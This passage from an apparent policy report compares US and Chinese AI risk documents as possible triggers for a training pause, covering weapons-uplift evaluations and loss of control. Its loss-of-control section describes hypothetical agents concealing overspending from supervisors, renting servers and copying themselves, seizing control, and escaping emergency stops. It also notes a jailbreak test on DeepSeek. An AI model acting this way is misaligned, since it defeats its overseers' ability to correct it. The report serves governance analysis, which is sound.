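- moderate overlap: lack of robustness, bias and discrimination, lack of interpretability, dangerous capabilities, and weak cybersecurity
- weak overlap: privacy

The catastrophic risks therefore ranked in the middle, below product quality. Poor reliability, one of the two closest matches, is unsuitable as a trigger.

The grade for dangerous capabilities also combines very different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on CBRN weapons and some on hacking, but little recognition in China that persuasion is a danger, and much less discussion of autonomy there than in the United States. Since a trigger would concern one specific danger, the separate findings are more useful than the overall grade.

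Governments agreed less on remedies than on risks. The overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting outside groups, and moderate on testing and registering models. It was weak on "input controls", the study's term for restrictions on data or computing power. That is discouraging for a pause in training, because limiting access to computing power is one of the most direct ways to enforce a pause.

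The grades are informed judgements more than measurements. The team did not calculate how often its coders agreed, so readers cannot tell which grades were hard to decide. The samples are also unbalanced. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies, compared with three of the American ones. The US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order.

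*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists 314 specific risks drawn from rules and prohibitions in eight government policies and sixteen policies from nine AI developers. Researchers read the policies line by line, without using language models, and recorded every risk named in them. They grouped the risks into 45 broader categories, then into 16 groups and finally into four classes. Five of the government policies were Chinese, two were European and one, Biden's order, was American.

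The five Chinese policies covered 23 of the 45 categories. The figure for Biden's order is uncertain, because the paper gives both 16 and 20. The number of categories common to China, the United States and the European Union is also unclear, since the paper counts seven but names ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in heavily regulated industries, such as medicine and law
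- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- unauthorised privacy violations
- misuse of sensitive types of data
- discrimination
- other crimes

The list includes only categories that the European Union also shared, so the United States and China may have had more in common than it shows. It does not include weapons or cyberattacks. The entry closest to a catastrophic risk is unsafe autonomous operation, which concerns uses such as running critical infrastructure without a person in charge.

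This is partly because the researchers wanted rules about prohibited uses, so they excluded company policies that tie a model's release to its abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. Their written summary of Biden's order also omits the whole group of security risks, even though the order covered cyberattacks. The absence of a catastrophic risk from the shared list is therefore weak evidence that the governments disagreed about it.

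The two studies reach different results on privacy because they used different tests. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* counts a category as shared if every government's policies mention it, and privacy qualifies. Siddiqui and colleagues also asked whether the two countries understood each category in the same way, and privacy was their weakest match. A catastrophic risk could likewise be named in both countries' documents but understood differently in each.

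### What the newer texts change

Both teams finished their coding before TC260 released Framework 1.0 in September 2024, and both relied on an American order that Trump has since revoked. In newer documents, the two governments have moved closer on some catastrophic risks and further apart on social harms.

China's main risk classification now explicitly lists weapons, and the Trump administration still includes them among its concerns, so a repeat of Siddiqui and colleagues' study would probably find a closer match on that risk. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, calls the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in Framework 2.0, in an explainer that Sheehan and Singer cite. It is less clear whether the two countries now match more closely on loss of control, because China has given it more prominence but the Action Plan has no equivalent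 warning.

Both studies found that US and Chinese documents name discrimination as a risk. The Action Plan orders deletions from NIST's framework that weaken the overlap on discrimination, misinformation and climate change. TC260, by contrast, expanded its coverage of climate by adding energy consumption and carbon emissions to Framework 2.0.

The US and Chinese positions on work have almost reversed. Of the government and company policies compared in AIR 2024, only Biden's executive order covered harm to workers. China's TC260 has since warned that AI reduces the value of labour and the demand for traditional jobs. The Trump administration acknowledges that AI will transform work, but its plan puts the subject under the heading of empowering American workers and proposes retraining, better statistics and a research hub.

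The number of shared categories could therefore fall between 2024 and 2026 even as the prospects for a trigger improve, because the categories the two countries no longer share were never good candidates for one.

### Political content and ideological bias

TC260 includes threats to "ideological security" among the dangers of AI-generated content. The corresponding category in AIR 2024 is "disrupting social order", which includes risks such as subverting state authority and damaging state interests. This category appeared only in Chinese regulations and the policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu. Those policies covered more than 90 percent of the risks in China's main generative AI regulation, which suggests that the companies wrote them to match the state's rules.

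The category has a long political history. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), Arcesati and Creemers comment on translated Chinese texts. Creemers writes that the leadership has worried about influences on public opinion since at least 1989, and that it puts managing threats to the regime ahead of AI's economic benefits. Arcesati describes how regulators were turning this priority into detailed technical standards to keep chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers.

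The American worry about political output is newer and has a different target. The Action Plan recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". This affects only companies that want federal contracts, whereas in China a company must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before legally launching it.

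Both governments see a model's political slant as a problem, but they want opposite results. An answer about Taiwan that satisfied a Chinese regulator could count as censorship in an American evaluation. These categories also don't lead directly to mass death, so negotiators looking for a trigger could leave them out without losing anything.

### Each country's technology as the other's risk

TC260's supply-chain entry is aimed at the United States without naming it. The committee warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions and technology barriers to disrupt the global supply of chips, software and tools. The American Action Plan promises such measures: stricter enforcement of chip export controls, new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment, and pressure on allies to follow. It also calls for the domestic AI industry to run on American products and keep adversaries' technology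 out of its infrastructure.

China fears losing access to foreign technology, while the United States fears depending on it, which complicates any pause that relies on restricting chips. If Washington proposed this as a safety measure, Chinese officials could cite their own framework and call the restrictions a supply-chain attack.

The suspicion extends to models. Under the Action Plan, CAISI also checks adversaries' AI systems for "malign foreign influence". Its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published at the end of September 2025, covered both technical and political questions. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist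 Party narratives as the American ones.

The result on malicious requests concerns a weakness that both governments have reason to fear, because criminals anywhere can exploit it. Chinese officials would find this result easier to accept if the report did not also grade the models on politics.

The plan calls for testing American models because the administration expects foreign adversaries to soon have any dangerous capabilities it finds in these models.

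TC260's entry on cognitive warfare is the closest Chinese equivalent to the American concern about foreign influence. The committee warns that AI can be used to spread fabricated news, interfere in other countries' internal affairs and threaten their sovereignty, and it recommends research on detecting AI-generated content. It does not name a perpetrator, but some Chinese scholars do. In an article discussed by Arcesati and Creemers, the academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argue that leadership in AI has become a means for the United States to maintain its hegemony, and they warn of Western cognitive warfare against China. Arcesati notes that such views became more common after Washington began restricting chip exports. They are part of the debate around Chinese policy but do not have the authority of an official list.

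### The dispute over *anquan*

Western analysts disagree about how much of the American idea of AI safety the word *anquan* covers. Sheehan has argued that Chinese policy documents have begun to use the term for international concerns too, including existential risks. Singer found further evidence of convergence in an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. He thought it showed a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards against catastrophe.

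Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, challenged this view in 2025. His main evidence is a set of generative AI standards that the CAC released that March, effective 1 November. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. To check that a model's answers are safe, developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly.

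One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and some academic research as possible terrorism. The set was sold as a supplement, so it is weaker evidence of official policy than the standards. But ten of the companies that signed the December pledge also contributed to the standards, and Colville concludes that the signatories probably understood "AI safety" in the same political sense.

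Colville and his colleagues also prompted three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Zhipu AI's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model suggested some, but also promoted official initiatives. This small test confirms that political control affects the finished models. It cannot show whether the same companies take the risks of weapons or loss of control seriously, because a developer that censors answers about Xinjiang can still test whether its model helps to make a pathogen.

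The dispute is narrower than it first appears. Colville agrees that scientists and policymakers should seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer, writing after the release of Framework 2.0, accept that content control will probably remain the priority in China's binding rules, and they see the framework's material on weapons and loss of control as an addition to that priority. A commentator quoted in China Daily made the stronger claim that Framework 2.0 further aligned China with international norms such as trustworthy AI, but a state newspaper has an obvious interest in presenting it that way.

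Sheehan and Singer's reading is enough for a shared trigger, because two governments can agree to act on one danger while disagreeing about what else belongs under "safety". Colville's evidence matters more for carrying out the agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities relevant to national security. Chinese testers might therefore have less experience with the measurements a trigger would need.

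Colville also cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information among the catastrophic risks of AI. On that view, some of what Beijing calls safety is itself a danger. Under an agreement to pause training when "AI safety" is at risk, each government could apply its own meaning of the term, so the text would have to name a specific capability or event in both languages.

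## Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The US and Chinese governments have come closer to naming the same AI capability on weapons of mass destruction than on any other subject. Both have described AI that makes it much easier for people without expert training to make or use such weapons, and at one point their wording is almost identical. Determining whether a model has this capability is harder than describing it. Assessments of models from the same few months of 2025 have reached opposite conclusions.

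### Biden's order and Framework 1.0

Biden's order lists weapons first among the examples in its definition of a dual-use foundation model (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The matching entry in Framework 1.0 covers misuse of "dual-use items and technologies", an export-control term for things with both civilian and military uses. The table compares the order's wording with the English text that TC260 published ten months later.

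| Element | Biden's order | Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "national security, economic security, and public health security" |
| What AI changes | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "greatly reducing the capability requirements" |
| For whom | "non-experts" | "non-experts" |
| What they could do | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
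| Which weapons | "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" | "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles" |
| Next example | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| Targets of hacking | "a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets" |

Framework 1.0 closely follows the order's clause. Both passages name the same public interests in the same order, use the same four verbs for what a non-expert could do, and then describe hacking in nearly the same terms. The Chinese entry omits the order's third example, a model that evades human control, because TC260 lists uncontrollable AI separately among ethical risks.

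Two groups working independently would be unlikely to produce so many matching details, but the resemblance does not prove that TC260 copied the order. In its introduction, the committee mentions Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative but no American document. Its drafters could have found the phrasing in a third text that repeated the order's definition. A translator could also have chosen standard English terms that made the translation more like the order than the Chinese original is.

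Biden's definition covers a model that performs well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whether or not anyone has misused it, whereas TC260 describes harm that follows from "improper use or abuse". A limit on training fits Biden's definition better, because such a limit has to apply before a user has done anything wrong.

The US and Chinese passages that match most closely are no longer current. Trump revoked the order, and TC260 has replaced Framework 1.0 twice.

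### Later American wording

AI 600-1 (2024), the generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, covers easier access to "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" for CBRN weapons or "other dangerous materials or agents". NIST keeps the order's concern with beginners, noting that language models could help most where people lack formal scientific training, by analysing and combining public knowledge.

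The agency also discusses chemical and biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on scientific data. These tools might help design new harmful agents. They would probably help trained scientists more than beginners, so a rule about non-experts might not cover them.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) quotes the order's definition and separately states that a model may "lower the barriers to the design, development, distribution, or use" of CBRN weapons. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* called the draft voluntary and invited comments until 15 March 2025.

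The draft explains the path to harm more clearly than the other texts do. It recommends that, before training a model, a developer work out who might misuse it, what chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. The institute counts only the *marginal risk*, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Someone who gets good advice from a model may still lack equipment, materials or a way to deliver the weapon, so controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model does.

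The Trump administration dropped the phrase about non-experts. Its 2025 Action Plan adds explosives to the CBRN weapons and does not specify who would develop any of them, though its biosecurity section concerns "malicious actors" who might use AI to help make harmful pathogens. The White House accord of September 2026 has companies monitor biological and chemical risks but omits nuclear ones.

### Framework 2.0: losing control of knowledge

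TC260 rewrote its weapons entry in 2025. Sheehan and Singer quote the new heading as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. "Loss of control" here means proliferation, the spread of dangerous knowledge beyond the people the state trusts with it, rather than an AI system escaping its operators. Sorting the official texts by that phrase would put this entry in the wrong category.

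According to China Daily, TC260 notes in the entry that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about such weapons. The committee warns that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system looks up documents and uses them to compose an answer. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably includes dual-use knowledge.

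By naming terrorists, the Chinese text comes closer to the reporting duty in Biden's order, which referred to "non-state actors" who might seek biological weapons. But terrorists are not the same group as non-experts. An extremist group may recruit a trained chemist, and a student with no training may not want to hurt anyone. A test that uses only beginners would give little information about the chemist.

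The change of emphasis from ability to knowledge matters more because it affects how the danger is tested. Testers can look for dangerous knowledge by asking a model questions, but to find out what a person can do with the model's help, they have to watch people work. NIST pointed out in 2024 that the effect of AI on chemical and biological misuse depends on whether access to information is one of the main barriers. A model could give people a lot of relevant knowledge, and they might still fail in the laboratory.

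### Which weapons

The lists share chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and differ at the edges. The table shows what each text names in addition.

| Text | Radiological | Explosives | Missiles | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Yes | No | No | Particular focus on biological weapons |
| AI 600-1 | Yes | No | No | Other dangerous materials or agents |
| AI 800-1 | Yes | No | No | Detailed guidance on chemical and biological misuse only |
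| Action Plan | Yes | Yes | No | Separate section on biosecurity |
| Framework 1.0 | No | No | Yes | Cyber weapons in the same entry |
| Framework 2.0 | No | No | Yes | Names extremists and terrorists |

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. TC260 may regard it as a kind of nuclear weapon, in which case the difference is only in the label. Missiles are a more substantial addition because they carry weapons and need not contain nuclear, chemical or biological material. Explosives are the hardest to include in a shared list. They are far more common than the other weapons, and a trigger that included them could require both countries to stop training AI models over a danger that police already deal with every day.

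Negotiators could avoid these disputes by limiting a trigger to chemical and biological weapons. American officials have already focused most of their testing guidance on these weapons. Both governments also name nuclear weapons, but these would be difficult to include because a realistic test might require questions and answers that each government keeps secret. Biden told the Energy Department to build tools for detecting nuclear threats in a model's output, but only to guard against those threats.

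### Different remedies

The governments describe the danger similarly but have chosen quite different countermeasures. In Framework 1.0, TC260 mainly proposes that developers select their data strictly before training and exclude sensitive material about weapons of mass destruction and missiles. The committee also recommends limiting a system's services to their intended purpose and improving the ability to trace how customers end up using it, so that nobody uses it to make weapons.

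Framework 2.0 keeps the instruction on training data almost unchanged, although its new description of the danger makes the instruction less convincing. A developer can remove a document from the training data, but a system that searches outside sources can still find it. Removing basic science would also make the model less useful in medicine and industry. An inspector from another country could not confirm the exclusion without examining the data, which companies guard closely.

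American documents put more weight on testing the finished or nearly finished model. Biden ordered companies to report test results, and under the Trump administration CAISI evaluates models by voluntary agreement. Testing gives direct evidence of what a model can do, but the developer still decides how to respond to the results.

Both administrations also proposed a safeguard outside AI, which is to screen laboratories' orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers would check both the requested sequence and the customer before delivery. Biden's executive order sought a framework to encourage this screening and make it a condition of federal research funding. The Action Plan would require institutions that receive such funding to use suppliers with strong screening, and the government would enforce the rule instead of accepting a supplier's word. The Trump administration also wants suppliers to share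 data on suspicious customers.

Screening works no matter which AI model a criminal has used, including open-weight models that no government can recall. Framework 1.0 includes no equivalent measure among its countermeasures for real-world risks. The US and China could agree to coordinate screening without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but this would not limit AI training.

### Testing the phrase on evidence

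To use "lowering the barrier for non-experts" as a condition, the two governments would have to decide who counts as a non-expert, what task the non-experts must complete, what help the comparison group may use, and how much the two groups' results must differ. The official texts don't specify most of this.

The US AI Safety Institute comes nearest to an answer in the appendix to AI 800-1 on chemical and biological misuse. It describes four kinds of evaluation:

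- automated benchmarks, which are large sets of standard questions with known answers
- assistant tasks, in which evaluators grade the guidance a model gives on a specific job
- expert assessment, in which specialists question the model and judge its answers
- uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not

Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote in January 2025 that leading models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than misuse. A trigger tied to such tasks might already have been met. In its guidance, the institute treats uplift studies as generally more reliable evidence of what people could do with a model's help. Some of these studies involve only computer work, others cover planning a whole attack without carrying out any step, and the most demanding take place in a laboratory. Evaluators can substitute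 harmless materials and tasks that require similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked with either mid-2025 language models or ordinary internet resources. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. From those counts, participants with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore consistent with AI reducing the chance of success, having no effect or more than doubling it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times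 as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

People with AI did better in four of the five individual laboratory tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect. The institute had warned in AI 800-1 that looking only at whether people complete a task can miss important changes, and it advised evaluators to measure speed and look closely at unusually successful participants.

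The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence that the models gave no help, and it did not test the much stronger models released since.

OpenAI reached the opposite practical conclusion in July 2025, at about the time the trial was running. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability and applied the stronger safeguards that come with that rating. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

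The standard of evidence and the baseline explain much of the difference. The trial's main comparison tested for evidence that AI helped, whereas OpenAI acted because it could not confidently rule this out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, compares a novice using the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, while the trial's comparison group had the internet of 2025. A model can improve greatly on the 2021 tools and still add almost nothing to the 2025 internet.

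Anthropic uses two thresholds, one for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it treated the lower threshold as reached but judged that the higher one had not been crossed. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors have money and organisation, so a clause about non-experts does not cover the most worrying part of the finding.

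Other developers group these weapons differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one misuse heading, while Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a domain for chemical and biological risks only.

Suppose a treaty required a pause whenever AI "substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts", and each measure in the table decided the matter alone.

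| Measure | Finding | Would training pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Studies available to NIST in 2024 | Minimal help beyond a search engine | No |
| Core task in the 2026 trial | 5.2 percent with AI, 6.6 percent without | No |
| All tasks in the trial, pooled | 1.4 times as likely, range 0.74 to 2.62 | Only if doubt counts in favour of a pause |
| OpenAI's rating of July 2025 | Novice uplift not proved, treated as possible | Yes |
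| Anthropic's lower threshold | Treated as reached | Yes |
| Anthropic's higher threshold | Not reached | No |

Some of these rows concern different models, so the answers do not all contradict one another. But the trial and OpenAI's rating date from the same summer. A government that wanted to continue training could cite the trial while its rival cited the rating, and both would be using the agreed words correctly.

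### State weapons programmes

Critics could object that a trigger based on these texts would restrain private individuals but not governments. Biden's reporting duty mentions non-state actors, and Framework 2.0 mentions extremists and terrorists, but none of the weapons entries covers a state using AI in its own weapons programme. Governments may have more to gain from AI in this field than beginners do, because they have trained scientists, secure laboratories and the means to build specialised models.

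Omitting state programmes is convenient for both countries. Both have nuclear arsenals, and each has publicly questioned the other's biological research. A clause on state programmes would require them to discuss activities they deny or keep secret, which could easily end negotiations.

A trigger against terrorist use does not require such an admission. It would depend on what a model enables a private person to do, which testers can measure without asking about military laboratories. Each government would also benefit if its rival complied, because an epidemic started by a private group would cross borders regardless of which country had trained the model.

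The United Nations Security Council took the same approach in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which China and the United States both supported. The resolution required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery away from non-state actors. It did not require countries with nuclear weapons to give them up or describe them. Its scope is also close to TC260's list, which includes missiles, a means of delivery.

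Some Chinese specialists already discuss AI in these terms. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a report from Tsinghua University's CISS on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn that terrorists and transnational criminal groups could use frontier models to endanger international peace. One chapter considers whether China and the United States can contain the risk together. CISS had discussed the subject in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. The researchers' interest does not commit Beijing, but it suggests that Chinese officials would find the subject familiar.

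The reply to the objection applies only to terrorism. A government could accept the trigger and pause its companies but continue to train models for its own weapons scientists. If the other side suspected this, it would have little reason to keep its own companies paused. The agreement would therefore have to specify whether the limit applied to government training runs, even if it didn't mention their purpose.

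### A candidate trigger and its verdict

Help with these weapons passes the first two of the four tests in a narrow form. It fails the third as currently worded, though an agreed measurement could fix that, and it fails the fourth outright.

Both governments have named the risk. The US Action Plan and the accord are current, but the evidence for China comes from the first two editions of its framework, which have both been replaced. TC260 expanded the weapons entry in the second edition, so it is unlikely to have dropped the subject from Framework 3.0, but a negotiator should quote the 2026 wording. The two governments describe the same path to harm for private misuse of a general-purpose model to make chemical or biological weapons. It is not clear that they do so for state programmes, explosives or specialised design tools.

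An observable sign would need a number instead of the word "substantially". For example, the governments could agree to pause all training runs above a set size if any general model made novices at least twice as likely as a group with internet access to complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks. The model would be tested with its safeguards removed. Both governments could publish the tasks because they would involve no weapon. More realistic tests would be much harder to share. The US AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider sharing detailed scenarios, specific pathogens and routes to harm only with a limited group, which probably would not include a rival government.

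Laboratory trials are slow, however. The novice trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. AI 800-1 suggests testing one model thoroughly in the laboratory and then comparing later models with it on cheaper tests. If a new model does clearly worse than one whose risk evaluators already consider manageable, they can reasonably skip the full trial. A model that does better would still need one, and frontier models usually do better than their predecessors.

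The governments would therefore have to decide whether training continues during the trial. Pausing it on suspicion would follow OpenAI's reasoning, but would delay the developer needlessly for several months if the suspicion proved wrong. Continuing would mean waiting for proof, and the developer might finish an even stronger model before the trial confirmed the danger. No official US or Chinese document settles this choice.

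Biden's reporting rule was the strongest duty to act that either country had imposed, but it has lapsed. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on overseeing the training and use of models that posed CBRN risks, but that request was not an order to stop training or using them. The review that Trump set up in June 2026 concerns cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as voluntary oversight without formal licensing. TC260's instruction to exclude weapons data is guidance.

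One American text, the draft AI 800-1, recommends that developers whose models are safe only while they remain confidential "adjust or halt further development" when they learn of an increased risk that outsiders could gain access. They should resume once they have dealt with that risk. The recommendation is voluntary and applies only when security around the model is poor, so a developer with excellent security could follow it and still continue training a model that had failed every test for weapons risks.

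## Loss of human control over AI systems

In the weapons entry of Framework 2.0, TC260 uses "loss of control" to mean the spread of dangerous knowledge to terrorists. The phrase usually refers to losing control of the AI system itself, but even then officials and experts apply it to several different problems. If a trigger were defined only as "loss of control", each government could decide for itself which of these problems counted.

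### Four problems with one name

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its computer servers. People might say the company had lost control of the agent in any of these cases:

- *Malfunction*: the agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files.
- *Evasion*: the agent exceeds a spending limit and conceals this from the engineers who supervise it.
- *Expansion*: the agent rents more servers without permission and starts copies of itself on them.
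- *Delegation*: the agent does what the company wants, but the company has dismissed everyone who knew how to run the servers, so nobody can overrule it in practice.

A malfunction is usually easy to notice because something stops working. Evasion is hard to observe because a system that evades its supervisors well looks obedient. Expansion leaves traces on machines, often ones that belong to someone else. Delegation has no clear starting point because it results from many separate decisions that people made willingly.

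The Tsinghua CISS glossary combines these problems in one proposed definition, under which an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition covers every malfunction, however small, including a chatbot's wrong answer. The second covers evasion and much of delegation. This breadth is reasonable in a glossary, but the definition is too broad to determine when a government should stop training, since none would do so over a wrong answer.

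### American passages

A clause in Biden's 2023 executive order covers models that permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The wording doesn't specify who does the evading, so it could include a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities as well as a model that hides from its developers. The order also required companies to share any test results on whether a model could copy or spread itself.

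NIST's AI 600-1 has no entry for either problem. Its closest entries cover confabulation, which is a form of malfunction, and over-reliance, which is delegation by a single user or office.

The US Action Plan's section on "interpretability, control, and robustness" mostly concerns malfunction, treating unpredictable output as an obstacle to using AI in defence. The plan recommends a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

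In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) similarly reads the section as recognising that interpretability matters for national security and defence uses. He thinks all the recommended steps would also help to secure frontier AI. One of them, a programme to advance "AI control systems", might address evasion of human control. AI safety researchers often use "AI control" for methods that keep a model safe even if it works against its developers. The administration does not define the term, so the research agency could fund that work or ignore it.

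The plan does not include loss of control among the national security risks it has CAISI test for, and the administration does not warn of what might happen if humans lost control of AI systems.

### Chinese passages

In Framework 1.0, TC260 uses the idea in two unrelated places. The entry on failures in sectors such as energy and transport includes "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks". This is malfunction, and a self-driving car that ignores its brakes would be an example. The entry on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" is about expansion. It lists five things an AI system might do:

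- acquire outside resources by itself
- copy itself
- become self-aware
- seek external power
- try to seize control from humans

Only the first two are easy to observe. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, but a trigger doesn't need one, because a program can copy itself to many machines whether or not it is self-aware.

Framework 2.0 repeats the list and adds countermeasures, but these address other problems. The principle that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" concerns what people delegate to AI, and could apply even to a perfectly obedient system. The emergency measures, circuit breakers and one-click control, are best suited to malfunctions, because an operator can switch off a faulty system once someone notices the fault. Nobody would have a reason to switch off a system that has concealed its behaviour, and a system that has copied itself elsewhere may keep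 running after an operator switches it off.

| Passage | Main problem | Also touches |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, definition | Evasion | None |
| Biden's order, results to report | Expansion (copying only) | None |
| AI 600-1 | No entry on loss of control | Malfunction, over-reliance |
| Action Plan, control research | Malfunction | Possibly evasion |
| Framework 1.0, failures in key sectors | Malfunction | None |
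| Framework 1.0, uncontrollable AI | Expansion | Seizing control from humans |
| Framework 2.0, final human authority | Delegation | Evasion |
| Framework 2.0, emergency stops | Malfunction | Evasion and expansion, if someone notices in time |

The best-known American and Chinese passages therefore describe different dangers. Biden's definition is about a system that hides what it does, and TC260's entry is about a system that gathers resources and power. A system could do both, but a test for one would often miss the other.

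### Growth in China

Loss of control seemed to get more attention in Chinese texts and less in American ones between 2024 and 2026. The Chinese increase is well supported, although TC260's description of the danger barely changed. Framework 2.0 keeps the five behaviours and adds that they might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. Its tone is slightly more tentative. The committee wrote in 2024 that "there is a risk", and in 2025 that such a leap "cannot be excluded" (translation in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

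Framework 2.0 expands the response to this risk. It has a new governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. TC260 also wants developers to test their models regularly for the risk. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the goal had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Jiang reports that Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

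More senior officials then took up the subject. The ministries' May 2026 policy on agents names "operational loss of control". In June, Premier Li Qiang told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). This source is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for his exact words.

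In July President Xi told China's main AI conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, collected statements that suggest China would cooperate, so its selection doesn't show how important loss of control is to Xi compared with his other concerns. In September AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had also flagged loss-of-control risks.

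Other evidence suggests that loss of control is a lower priority in China. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly capable general AI could escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. TC260's report on agents identifies eleven security threats, most of them everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also includes measures for limiting agents' autonomy and intervening in their operation, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets as showing some concern about human control.

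A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that before the spring of 2026, AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but the leadership had not made up its mind about it. Later statements by Li and Xi made the concern more visible, though neither set a limit on AI development.

### Decline and partial return in the United States

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which contained the only US presidential definition that named evasion of human control as a risk. The order had also required developers to share the results of tests for self-copying. Trump's AI Action Plan restored neither the definition nor the requirement, but it did propose new research on controlling AI systems.

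Trump did not restore the warning about loss of control in the two documents he issued in June 2026. The memorandum requires only the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", and the executive order covers only cyber capabilities.

The White House accord of 29 September goes further because the companies agreed to monitor their models for alignment and unintended hacking. An AI system that hacks without instructions is one form of expansion, so a text signed by the president again covers the subject. However, the government has not classified loss of control as a national risk or told an agency to watch for it. Trump had also dismissed the need for rules two weeks before the accord, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026).

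### Human control and party control

Hong Yanqing, the Beijing law professor who praised Framework 2.0's treatment of extreme risks, sees the framework as changing what Chinese policy covers. He writes in his explainer, translated by Sheehan and Singer, that it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and he cites AI "evolving uncontrollable behavior" as an example. He also said in China Daily that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival.

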